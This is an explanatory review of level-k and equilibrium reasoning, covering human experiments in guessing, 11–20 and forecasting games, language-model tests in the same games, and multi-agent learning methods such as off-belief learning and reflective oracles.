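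The algorithm still finds the outcome in steps, but each player responds to the average of the other's earlier strategies, with a pull towards the defaults. Jacob and colleagues therefore also describe RECO as a version of RSA with averaging. Average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to a single strategy. This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, so the model leaves some uncertainty about which outcome the players reach.

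RECO can explain an inference that basic RSA cannot. "I started the car" suggests that the car started normally, while "I got the car to start" suggests trouble. Both expressions are literally true of both situations, so every entry in the table is 1, and so is the cross ratio. Priors, costs, sharpness and normalisation don't change this ratio, so an RSA listener interprets the two expressions identically after any number of steps. In RECO, the players gain by using different expressions for different situations, and they save effort by keeping the short one for the common situation.

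On four reference games, RECO's predictions had a correlation of 0.960 with people's answers, compared with 0.951 for RSA and 0.950 for RD-RSA, when each model used its best settings. RD-RSA did better than RECO on one of the four games. On a larger set of colour descriptions, RECO identified the intended colour 83.6% of the time, RSA 83.4%, and a listener who took every word literally 83.3%. These differences are too small to show that people search for an equilibrium instead of reasoning in steps, and the colour task hardly seems to require either.

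## Do people's expectations converge or oscillate?

In a guessing game, an experimenter can compare each answer with the number that one, two or three steps would produce. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with 166 people in ten groups of 15 to 18. Everyone in a group chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to a target won 20 German marks, about $13. The target was the average multiplied by 1/2, 2/3 or 4/3, depending on the group, and this fraction is the feedback slope. Each group played four rounds, and Nagel wrote all the numbers on the blackboard after each one.

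The first-round averages were 27, 37 and 60. In the groups with a fraction below 1, nobody chose the equilibrium of 0. Nagel assumed that reasoning starts at 50 and drew a range around the answer for each number of steps. When the target was two thirds of the average, these ranges ran from 30 to 37 for one step and from 20 to 25 for two. For both fractions below 1, almost half of the choices fell within the ranges for one or two steps, and at most 10% of players took more than two. The best choice in the two-thirds groups was about 25, which is close to the answer after two steps. A player who reasoned to 0 would have lost.

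Camerer and colleagues fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to 24 sets of guessing-game data. For each set, they chose the average level τ that brought the model's average guess closest to the actual one. The 24 estimates have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (The paper's introduction gives 1.61 as the median, but it is the mean of the listed values.) The table shows some of the groups.

| Group | People | Average guess | Estimated τ |
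|---|---|---|---|
| Community college students, three per game | 24 | 47.5 | 0.1 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Many of these samples are small. For the chief executives, any value from 0.3 to 1.8 is plausible. A high estimate may also reflect what people expect of their opponents rather than how well they reason. Incentives seem to matter too. In one game, the estimate at least doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4, although only 14 people played for the larger prize.

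Across 60 games of other kinds, the median estimate was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21.

### The 11–20 game

A player in Nagel's game might guess low after working through repeated best responses, removing dominated choices, or hearing that the answer is 0. Arad and Rubinstein designed the game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012) to make best-response steps easier to recognise. It pays a bonus of 20 shekels for requesting exactly one less than the other player. The natural starting point is 20, the largest amount a player can be certain of receiving. Undercutting takes nothing from the other player, so players have no reason to avoid it out of kindness.

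The players were 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column of the table gives the average payoff that each request would have earned against their actual choices.

| Request | Equilibrium | Students | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | at most 14.2 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
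| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |

About three quarters of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to three, two and one steps of reasoning. The best request was 17, so a fourth step would have cost them a little money.

After the game, Arad and Rubinstein asked the students to explain their choices. Almost all who chose 18 or 19 described a chain of undercutting, as did 77% of those who chose 17. One student described four steps, and nobody described more. Students who requested less than 17 often said that they had guessed. These explanations fit the choices well, although people may invent reasons after the fact. Six students noticed that the chain returns to 20 after reaching 11.

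The students might have stopped early because 20 was not a salient enough starting point, or because each step cost them a shekel. Arad and Rubinstein tested one variant that made 20 more attractive and another that made undercutting cheaper, but neither led to deeper reasoning.

Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, also found shallow reasoning, and it hardly changed when people played repeatedly. Under time pressure, choices moved closer to equilibrium, perhaps by coincidence. So choices near equilibrium don't necessarily result from more thought.

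### Rearranging the boxes

Goeree and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students in Zurich, half of whom played a version with amounts from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 8. The amounts appeared in a row of ten boxes, and a player won the bonus by choosing the box just left of the other player's. In the basic version, the amounts rose from 11 on the left to 20 on the right. The results resembled those from Tel Aviv, with 77% of choices one to three steps from 20.

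The researchers then rearranged the other amounts but left 20 on the right. In the most extreme version, the row was 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, followed by 20. If players start at 20 and move one box left with each step, the order of the amounts should not matter, and most players should have chosen the boxes containing 11, 12 and 13. Instead, many chose 19 at the far left, which would take nine steps.

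Given the payoffs, a player who expects others to be somewhat unpredictable should find 19 attractive. Choosing 19 pays more on average than choosing 20 if the other player has just a 5% chance of choosing 18. Choosing 11 pays more than choosing 20 only if the other player has at least a 45% chance of choosing 20, and 27% of players chose 20. In noisy introspection, players take this into account because they allow for errors at every layer of their reasoning.

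Goeree and colleagues fitted several models to the basic 11–20 game and used them to predict choices in the other five games. In all of these models, players make an error less often when it would lose them more money. The researchers also asked participants how many of the 23 others in their session would choose each box, and compared the answers with the models. In the table, a score of 0% means a prediction was as good as assuming random choice, and 100% means it was as good as knowing the actual frequencies.

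| Model | Choices | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k, starting from 20 | 60% | −5% |
| Level-k, starting from random choice | 49% | −1% |
| Nash equilibrium | 63% | at most 44% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 79% | 66% |
| Noisy introspection | 81% | 64% |

The level-k models did worse than random at predicting beliefs because they assume that each player is certain what the opponent will do. Most participants spread their guesses over three to seven boxes, which is strong evidence against that certainty. It is weaker evidence against reasoning in steps, because a player can reason that way without being certain. Arad and Rubinstein had pointed out that 18 is the best request for anyone who thinks more than 52.5% of players will choose 19.

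The two best models predicted the group's choices about equally well. In the quantal response equilibrium, everyone follows the same probabilities, while in this version of noisy introspection, people reason to different depths. Individual choices help to distinguish the models. Each participant played every game three times without learning the results, and made the same choice all three times in 27% of cases. The equilibrium model predicted 6% and noisy introspection 17%. So people differ from one another in lasting ways, even more than noisy introspection predicts.

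### Do people have a fixed level?

If a level measures how well someone reasons strategically, it should carry over from one game to another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested this with 116 students at Ohio State University, who played ten games without learning any results along the way.

Four of the ten games were undercutting games, in which a player could win $10 by choosing a number exactly one below the opponent's. The other six were two-person guessing games, in which each player had a different range of numbers and tried to match a multiple of the opponent's guess. The table shows how often a player had the same estimated level in two games.

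| Games compared | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| One estimate from each family | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Students' levels of reasoning carried over between similar undercutting games, barely between guessing games, and not at all between the two families. Knowing which of two students reasoned further in the undercutting games didn't help predict which would reason further in the guessing games. Scores on tests of intelligence, memory and the ability to read emotions from people's eyes were mostly unrelated to the levels.

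Georganas and colleagues suggest that reasoning in levels is only one of several rules of thumb people have. Instructions may affect which rule they use. In the guessing games, 14% of choices exactly matched a level or the equilibrium, compared with 49% in an earlier experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford. Participants in the earlier experiment had received longer instructions and had to pass a test on finding best responses. Some of the evidence for levels may therefore come from people whom the experimenters had just taught to find a best response.

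The statistical method can also assign players to levels of reasoning they don't use. A level-1 player expects a random opponent, so small departures from the best response reduce the player's expected payoff only slightly. A model with payoff-sensitive errors therefore attributes a wide range of choices to level 1. Georganas and colleagues point out that even randomly generated choices would usually make level 1 look like the most common type. This is a good reason to doubt estimates based only on choices, especially when few choices match a level exactly.

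### Guessing again after seeing the result

When one of Nagel's groups played the two-thirds game for four rounds, the average guess fell from 37.7 to 20.2, 10.0 and 3.2. The guesses fell mainly because players started from a lower belief each round, not because they learned to reason more deeply. If we count steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth in every later round. A group in which everyone took exactly two steps would have gone from 37.7 to 16.8, 7.4 and 3.3.

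Nagel's own explanation is even simpler, because it doesn't require anyone to calculate a best response. Players who had cut too little from the previous average tended to cut more next time, and those who had cut too much tended to cut less. On average, 73% of the changes by players who had not won fit this rule.

When the target was 4/3 of the average, guesses moved toward the upper limit. The proportion of players choosing 100 rose from 16% in the second round to 59% in the third and 68% in the fourth. Some of the others wrote that they were trying to bring the average back down, or that a share of the prize was too small to bother with the obvious answer.

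### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

Guessing games have positive feedback, because a higher average raises the target. Economists study both positive and negative feedback with forecasting markets, in which participants predict a price that depends on the average of their predictions. Peter Heemeijer and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in 2009. According to a summary by Evans and colleagues, prices were stable with negative feedback but could fluctuate with positive feedback.

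This happens even though a positive slope below 1 should lead steadily to the equilibrium, probably because mistakes are harder to notice when the slope is positive. Suppose the average forecast is 10 above the equilibrium. With a slope of 0.9, the price is 9 above it, so a typical forecaster misses by only 1 and has little reason to change. With a slope of −0.9, the price is 9 below the equilibrium and the forecaster misses by 19. People who extrapolate trends also push the price further in the same direction when feedback is positive.

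Strong negative feedback is less predictable. In Bao and Duffy's experiment, some markets with a slope below −1 settled and others didn't.

Evans and colleagues extended that experiment with 372 participants in 62 markets of six. Participants forecast the price of widgets for imaginary firms over 50 rounds. They knew the supply and demand equations. They were paid for accuracy and earned nothing in a round if their forecast missed by more than about 4. The price was a constant plus the average forecast times a slope of −0.9, −2 or 0.5, with a little random noise.

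The constant began at 60 and rose to 90 in round 20 or round 50. In some markets it also fell to 45 in round 45. A message announced each change before participants made their forecasts. This design helps measure levels because earlier rounds give everyone the same natural starting belief, the recent price. The table shows what a participant at each level should forecast when the constant rises to 90, assuming the price had settled beforehand and cannot go below zero.

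| Forecast | Slope −0.9 | Slope −2 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (old equilibrium) | 31.6 | 20 | 120 |
| Level 1 | 61.6 | 50 | 150 |
| Level 2 | 34.6 | 0 | 165 |
| Level 3 | 58.9 | 90 | 172.5 |
| New equilibrium | 47.4 | 30 | 180 |

Evans and colleagues counted a forecast as matching if it was within 3 of one of these values. In the first round, 47% of forecasts matched, rising to 64% after the first announcement and 66% after the second. With stricter or looser limits, the last two figures range from about 50% to 70%. Some of these matches must be luck, because a number picked at random between 0 and 90 would have matched about a quarter of the time in the markets with negative feedback.

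After the first announcement, 24% of participants were at level 1, 25% were near the new equilibrium, and only 9% were at level 2 or 3. Response times support the classification. In rounds with an announcement, participants classified as level 3 took about 20 seconds longer than those classified as level 0.

Prices came close to equilibrium within ten rounds at slopes of −0.9 and 0.5, and again soon after each announcement. At a slope of −2, prices took longer to approach equilibrium and never met the researchers' standard of being within 3 of equilibrium in 85% of rounds.

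### Learning and levels combined

Evans and colleagues explain these results with a model that combines reasoning in levels with learning from past prices:

1. After every round, the level-0 forecast moves part of the way towards the latest price.
2. Each higher level calculates the price that would result if everyone else were one level lower.
3. Some people switch to the level that would have been most accurate in the last round. The larger a person's error, the more likely that person is to switch.

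They prove that the price settles at equilibrium if the slope is between −1 and 1 and never settles if it is above 1. Below −1, the outcome depends on the mixture of levels. In the market with a slope of −2, after the constant rises to 90, the price falls to zero if everyone forecasts 50, as level 1 does. But if two thirds of participants forecast 20 and one third forecast 50, the average forecast is 30, and so is the price. The market reaches its new equilibrium immediately, although nobody forecast 30. A mixture of levels can therefore be stable when a population at any single level would not be.

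The model also explains why people sometimes reduce their depth of reasoning. In the markets with a slope of 0.5, 25% of the participants the researchers could classify were at level 0 after the first announcement, 57% were at level 1 and 12% were near equilibrium. If the price had settled at 120 beforehand, this mixture would have raised it to about 163. Someone who correctly calculated the new equilibrium of 180 would have missed by 17 and earned nothing, while a level 2 prediction would have been almost exactly right. After such errors, some participants switched to the level that had just predicted the price best.

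Participants' depth of reasoning rose over time when the slope was −0.9 or 0.5. It didn't rise when the slope was −2, where some participants expected the recent price and others expected the equilibrium.

The combined model reproduced prices better than its parts did. The table shows the average squared error in the markets with two announcements.

| Model | Slope −0.9 | Slope −2 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
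| Equilibrium | 13.2 | 51.8 | 37.2 |
| Learning from past prices only | 22.3 | 63.4 | 50.5 |
| Fixed levels with an adapting level 0 | 12.4 | 422.7 | 20.8 |
| Combined model | 6.0 | 48.4 | 19.8 |

The comparison with equilibrium favors the combined model because the researchers fitted two parameters to the same prices. Even so, at −2 the model had almost no advantage over equilibrium.

### Do individual forecasts alternate?

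At slopes of −0.9 and −2, the forecasts in the table of levels alternate above and below the new equilibrium. García-Schmidt and Woodford designed their continuous version of reflection to avoid this alternation because they found such jumps implausible. George-Marios Angeletos and Karthik Sastry wrote in 2021 that they knew of no experimental evidence for the pattern and suspected it was an unintended "bug" in the theory.

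Evans and colleagues answer by pointing to individual participants whose forecasts followed the alternating levels over time. These cases show that some people reason this way, but not that the pattern is common. Most participants didn't reach level 2 or 3, so they had no opportunity to alternate within a single round.

A level-1 forecast also fits the version of continuous reflection in which people reconsider one at a time. With a slope of −0.9, the first person to reconsider after the announcement would respond to everyone else's old forecast of 31.6 by forecasting 61.6, as level 1 does. Level 2 is also hard to identify in this market, because its forecast of 34.6 is only 3 above the old price. The markets with a slope of −2 provide a clearer test because levels 2 and 3 forecast 0 and 90 there, while people who reconsider one at a time would stay between 30 and 50.

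The two sides are also partly discussing different things. García-Schmidt and Woodford's argument mainly requires the average expectation in an economy to move smoothly, which it can do even if some individuals' expectations jump back and forth. The participants in the experiment also knew the exact equation for a single price. Households hearing a central bank's announcement have no such equation, so they may find it much harder to take even a second step of reasoning.

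### Groups that cycle

Frey and Goldstone (2012), in *Cyclic game dynamics driven by iterated reasoning*, studied a game with no stable choice. In their Mod Game, each player chooses one of 24 numbers arranged in a circle and scores a point for every other player whose number is exactly one below theirs, with 1 counting as one above 24. The only equilibrium for the groups they tested is to choose at random. The participants were 123 psychology students, who played 200 rounds in groups of 2 to 10, with six seconds for each choice.

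Players gathered around the same numbers and moved around the circle together, advancing by an average of 4.7 numbers per round, so a full circuit took about five rounds. They scored more points than they would have by choosing at random. Over the 200 rounds, their speed rose by about 1.7 numbers per round.

The players in the Mod Game had little reason to break the cycle, because one player's point takes nothing from the others and staying close together gives everyone more chances to score. In matching pennies, a player who moved so predictably would lose to anyone who noticed.

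Frey and Goldstone convert the speed of 4.7 numbers per round into 2.35 steps of reasoning by assuming that each step adds two numbers. This agrees with other experiments, but the agreement depends on that assumption. The rules of the game suggest instead that a player who takes no steps repeats the last choice and that each step adds one, in which case the same speed would equal 4.7 steps. The speed also varied between groups, with one settling at 12 numbers per round and another accelerating until it was in effect going backwards around the circle.

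The students may not have reasoned in steps every round. Frey and Goldstone acknowledge that six seconds leave little time for this and that players could have just matched their group's pace. Many participants described a chain of reasoning about others, but someone who had only learned to jump five places ahead would have produced the same data.

### Why some groups settle and others do not

The feedback slope explains most of these differences. It was between −1 and 1 in Nagel's groups with a target of 1/2 or 2/3 of the average, and in the markets with slopes of −0.9 and 0.5. People in these groups and markets could take different numbers of steps, or make mistakes, and still move towards the equilibrium together. With a slope of 4/3, the guesses stopped only at the limit. In the Mod Game, the best response to a group that has gathered on one number is always one higher, which is a slope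 of exactly 1 plus a constant. On a line, this would make choices drift endlessly, but the game's numbers form a circle, so the choices cycle endlessly.

The best response also keeps changing in the 11–20 game, yet Lindner and Sutter found that play changed little when people repeated it. The payoffs may explain this. In Tel Aviv, every request from 16 to 20 earned 20 to 23 shekels on average, so players would have gained little by changing their request. The variety of choices kept the incentive to change weak, much as a mixture of levels can keep a market with a slope of −2 near equilibrium.

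Convergence also depends on how quickly players adjust. Reinhard Selten proved in 1991 that, in a large class of games with mixed equilibria, players who anticipate one another's adjustments will return to an equilibrium after a small disturbance if they learn slowly enough. The players of the Mod Game changed their choices by several places every round, so their cycles are consistent with Selten's result. The cycles show that anticipating others is not enough to produce convergence when people adjust quickly.

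People in a group may still disagree after the price settles. A price of 30 in the market with a slope of −2 could mean that everyone forecast 30, or that two thirds forecast 20 and one third forecast 50. Evans and colleagues found that individual forecasts in these markets still varied widely even when the price was near equilibrium. An experimenter needs each person's forecasts to tell the two cases apart, and preferably an announced change after which different ways of reasoning lead to different forecasts.

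## What do artificial agents do when they reason in levels?

Experiments on people rarely show whether a player stops reasoning early because of limited ability or beliefs about the opponents. This is easier to study in artificial agents, because a researcher can run the same agent thousands of times, tell it how far its opponent reasons, and read the reasoning it writes before it chooses. Researchers have tested language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, in many of the same games as people. They have also built agents that learn in levels from the start.

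### Low guesses and a famous game

Language models usually guess lower than people in the game where players guess two thirds of the average. In a study by Alekseenko and colleagues, included in Po Han Teo's review of 15 studies, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), models guessed about 18 and people guessed 37. A guess of 18 lies between levels 2 and 3. But many textbooks and websites explain this game, so a model may give a low number because it has learned the published answer.

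A later experiment, reported in Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), used six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the prompt, Teo stated the rules for a group of 18, asked the model to think about which number had the best chance of winning, and told it to reply with only that number. Teo ran 30 copies for each combination of settings.

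Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the exceptions make the guesses hard to interpret as depth of reasoning. The largest model answered 44.44 almost every time. This doesn't match any level of reasoning that starts from 50, because level 0 guesses 50 and level 1 guesses 33.3. It is 100 × (2/3)², the highest guess left after two rounds of removing dominated guesses, and it often appears in explanations of the game. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when Teo stored its parameters with 4 bits each, 44.5 with 8 bits and 39.2 with 16. Counting steps from 50 would put this model at level 10 with 4-bit parameters and below level 1 with 8-bit or 16-bit parameters.

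Removing a game's name is one way to test whether a model is recalling the solution. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved textbook games perfectly but did much worse on unnamed tables of random zero-sum payoffs. There it came close to equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting only the best of four attempts. Always choosing the action with the least bad worst outcome would have succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28%. The model had relied on recall at first, but it could learn to compute. After training on solved games with two or three actions, it succeeded in 61% of games with five.

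A low guess can also lose. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had models play the guessing game against recorded human guesses. The older GPT-4.1 won 17% of sessions and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%, although GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on questions from an economics contest (95% against 78%). Whether 17% is a good score depends on the size of the group, which determines the odds of winning by chance. The comparison suggests that knowing more economics doesn't help much in predicting how far other people will reason.

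### Ten steps on request

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games in which almost every level of reasoning up to 10 leads to a different choice. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with about 3,200 trials per model.

- In a version of the 11–20 game, players request 50 to 70 and gain 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 for asking 1 less.
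- In an all-pay auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12.
- In a demand game, two players each claim part of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant gets 80% of her claim and the other gets nothing.
- In a ring game, five players choose numbers from 1 to 20. Each receives that number, plus 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour or 3 for choosing exactly 7 more than the right neighbour.

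In one condition, the prompt gave the opponent's level, from 0 to 9. It described the first four levels in words ("a basic strategic thinker") and named the others by number. In the other condition, the model could look at 30 of the opponent's past choices, generated by a noisy best response. The table shows the range of the four models' scores, with the least noisy histories in the last column.

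| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown past choices |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 variant | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |

The ring game gives the best evidence of reasoning. Players at levels 0 to 9 choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model that kept subtracting 3 would go wrong at level 4. In the other games, the choice changes by the same amount at nearly every level, so a model could find the choice at the ninth level without working through the first eight.

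When told the opponent's level, Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game, but it was within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials. Each best response it worked out was correct, but it took one step too few. The error began where the prompt switched from describing levels to numbering them, so the wording, rather than the depth of reasoning, may be the cause.

To compare reasoning with action, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each player's written reasoning without seeing the player's own choice, and extracted the choice the player expected from its opponent. When the prompt gave the opponent's level, the written expectation and the action almost always implied the same depth. This rules out models routinely describing one depth and playing another, but it doesn't prove that the writing produced the action.

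The low scores in the last column are partly due to the scoring. Zhang and Sarkar counted only the best response to the opponent's most common choice as correct, but this is often not the best response to a noisy history. In the demand game, a level-3 opponent claims 17 about 44% of the time and usually a little less otherwise. Against this opponent, the "correct" claim of 16 earns 5.7 on average, while 13 earns 9.4. In the 11–20 variant, models shown a level-9 opponent's history chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar interpret this as falling back on the level-0 choice instead of the "correct" 50. But that opponent requests 52 only about 76% of the time, so 50 earns about 68 on average, while 70 always earns 70.

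The first column has a different limitation. The prompt told the models how many steps to take, so the results measure what they can do, not what they would do without that instruction. A model that can take ten steps on request may still take only one or two in an ordinary guessing game.

### Holding a level in a repeated game

Teo's main conclusion is that language models are "static" level-k players, which pick a level to suit the type of game and keep it from round to round. The evidence comes from a ten-round public goods game. In each round, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. In the human experiment Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Across 360 combinations of model size and settings, the models' contributions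 stayed flat or rose in nearly all cases. The largest model also did not respond to a notice that the final round had come, at four of the five randomness settings Teo tried.

These contributions are a poor measure of reasoning level, because contributing nothing is a dominant action and selfish players at every level above 0 would do it. A flat path also doesn't show that the models failed to respond to earlier rounds. When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, which is a feedback slope between 0 and 1. Four copies that react this way soon reach a shared contribution and stay there, even if each one revises its forecast every round. Human groups, by contrast, include some free riders, whose low contributions lead the others to contribute less.

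Taking a fixed number of steps would not distinguish the models from people, because two steps remained the most common depth throughout Nagel's repeated guessing game. Teo's guessing game had only one round, so we can't tell from it whether the models' depth would also stay the same over repeated rounds.

People change their guesses when they face different opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, found that people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people. People who had worked out the best choice in the two-player version were more likely to adjust.

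Some models respond to past rounds. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 50 GPT-5 agents decided whether to pay an announced cost to join a project that was worth more when more agents joined. The equilibrium depends only on the current cost. When costs rose steadily and the others' choices mattered little, seeing three past rounds cut the typical error in the number of participants from 6 to 1. When costs jumped up and down, the error fell only from 16 to 7 in one sequence. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly extrapolated trends. But in another sequence with jumping costs, the error fell from 17 to 3, so history sometimes helped a lot even without a trend to extrapolate.

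### Training all the levels together

Researchers can also use levels to train agents. A common test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that practise only with copies of themselves often invent conventions that fail with any other partner, such as using a hint about red to mean "discard your oldest card".

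Brandon Cui and colleagues (2021) used *synchronous k-level training*. Level 0 plays at random, and all the higher levels train at the same time, each learning to respond better to the current version of the level below. From level 2 up, each agent therefore practises with a partner that keeps changing, which prepares it for a wider range of behaviour.

With a fixed number of levels, training settles from the bottom up if each learner finds a unique best response once the level below it stops changing. Level 0 never changes, so level 1 settles, then level 2, and so on. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to find exact best responses. Even if every level settles, the strategies at successive levels don't have to become more alike. In matching pennies, they would repeat every four levels.

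In Hanabi, the agents cooperated with independently trained partners about as well as agents from an earlier method that required a list of the game's symmetries. Cui and colleagues improved the results by training an extra agent to respond to all the levels. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, say the combined method achieved state-of-the-art performance.

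### Off-belief learning

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced *off-belief learning* in 2021 to make independently trained agents arrive at the same conventions. An agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed starting policy, usually random play, had chosen them. But it plans its future moves assuming that everyone will follow the new policy it is learning. An ordinary level-1 player, by contrast, expects its partner to keep playing randomly.

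If a partner chooses hints at random, a hint about red reveals only which cards are red, so the agent learns to use hints for their literal content. The procedure can then repeat, starting from the learned policy. In the second round, an agent can consider why a sensible partner gave that hint rather than another, as a listener does when a speaker says "some" instead of "all".

Each round has a unique solution if the game has a limited length, the starting policy could have produced every move, and a small fixed amount of noise settles near-ties. The starting policy determines what every past move means, so one can find the right choice at each point by working backwards from the last move. Two laboratories that use the same starting policy and solve each round exactly would get the same agent. After four rounds, Hanabi agents scored about 24 out of 25, both with copies of themselves and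 with independently trained partners.

### Anticipating the other learners' updates

When several agents learn at once, each usually improves its policy against the others' current policies, which are about to change. In K-level policy gradients, Reddi and colleagues let agents anticipate these changes:

1. Each agent computes an ordinary update, a small move in the direction that most improves its own result.
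2. It returns to its original policy and computes the update again, assuming that the others have made theirs.
3. It repeats this K times in total and keeps only the last update.

The effect appears in a small zero-sum game where one agent controls x and earns xy, while the other controls y and loses the same amount. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update multiplies the agents' distance from equilibrium by the following factor.

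| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Ordinary updates spiral outwards, but anticipating a single update turns the spiral inwards.

Reddi and colleagues prove that the anticipated updates converge as K grows if the learning rate is below 1/(L(n − 1)). Here n is the number of agents and L is the largest effect that a change in the others' policies can have on an agent's direction of improvement. This condition keeps the feedback slope of the anticipation below 1.

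They also prove that, under further conditions on how the payoffs curve, agents with infinite K approach a "local Nash equilibrium" if they start close enough to it. They define this as a point where no agent can see a direction of improvement, even if its choice is the worst one nearby. Their extension of the claim to every finite K is incorrect, because the example meets their conditions and ordinary updates (K = 1) still move away from the equilibrium.

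In simulated battles from the video game StarCraft II, teams trained with K = 2 matched or beat all other methods on 9 of 11 maps. Higher values of K usually brought little further improvement, and computing time grew roughly in proportion to K.

### Reflective oracles

All these methods need a starting policy and a stopping point. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed an alternative in which agents consult a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability above p?", even if the program consults the same oracle. For programs that always finish, the oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

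The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose Moriarty asks whether Holmes will get out at Dover with probability above 0.4, and goes to Dover if the answer is yes. Holmes asks whether Moriarty will go to Dover with probability above 0.6, and gets out at Canterbury if the answer is yes. If the oracle always said yes to Moriarty, he would always go to Dover. Holmes would then also hear yes and get out at Canterbury, which would make Moriarty's answer false. Always saying no to Moriarty fails in the same way. The only consistent oracle says yes to each man 60% of the time. This produces the Nash equilibrium without any chain of reasoning.

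Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem like the one in Nash's proof to prove that a reflective oracle exists. They also proved that agents using the oracle to choose best responses play a Nash equilibrium.

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor used such oracles to solve a problem about learning. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if they initially give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is hard to guarantee, because the best response to beliefs about a set of strategies often lies outside that set. A level-k player has this problem, since her own strategy is not among those she considers. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to all reasonable beliefs about the set. Players who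 choose from it can therefore give some probability to one another's actual strategies.

The construction is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that gets as close as we like to each of the oracle's answers. But the program can't tell how close its current estimate is, and no general method can calculate how long to wait, so a player with a deadline could not use the construction. The result matters for agents that might face any program, but a single small game doesn't require it, and the railway game can be solved with two equations.

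The existence of an equilibrium also doesn't determine which one the agents play. In the matching game, suppose each player asks an oracle whether the other will show heads with probability above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes. An oracle is consistent if it always answers yes, always answers no, or answers yes half the time. Players who share an oracle that always gives the same answer will always match, but they will never match if one player's oracle always answers yes and the other's always answers no. A program that approximates an oracle must settle on one of these, but its choice can depend on details unrelated to the game, such as the order in which it considers possible answers.
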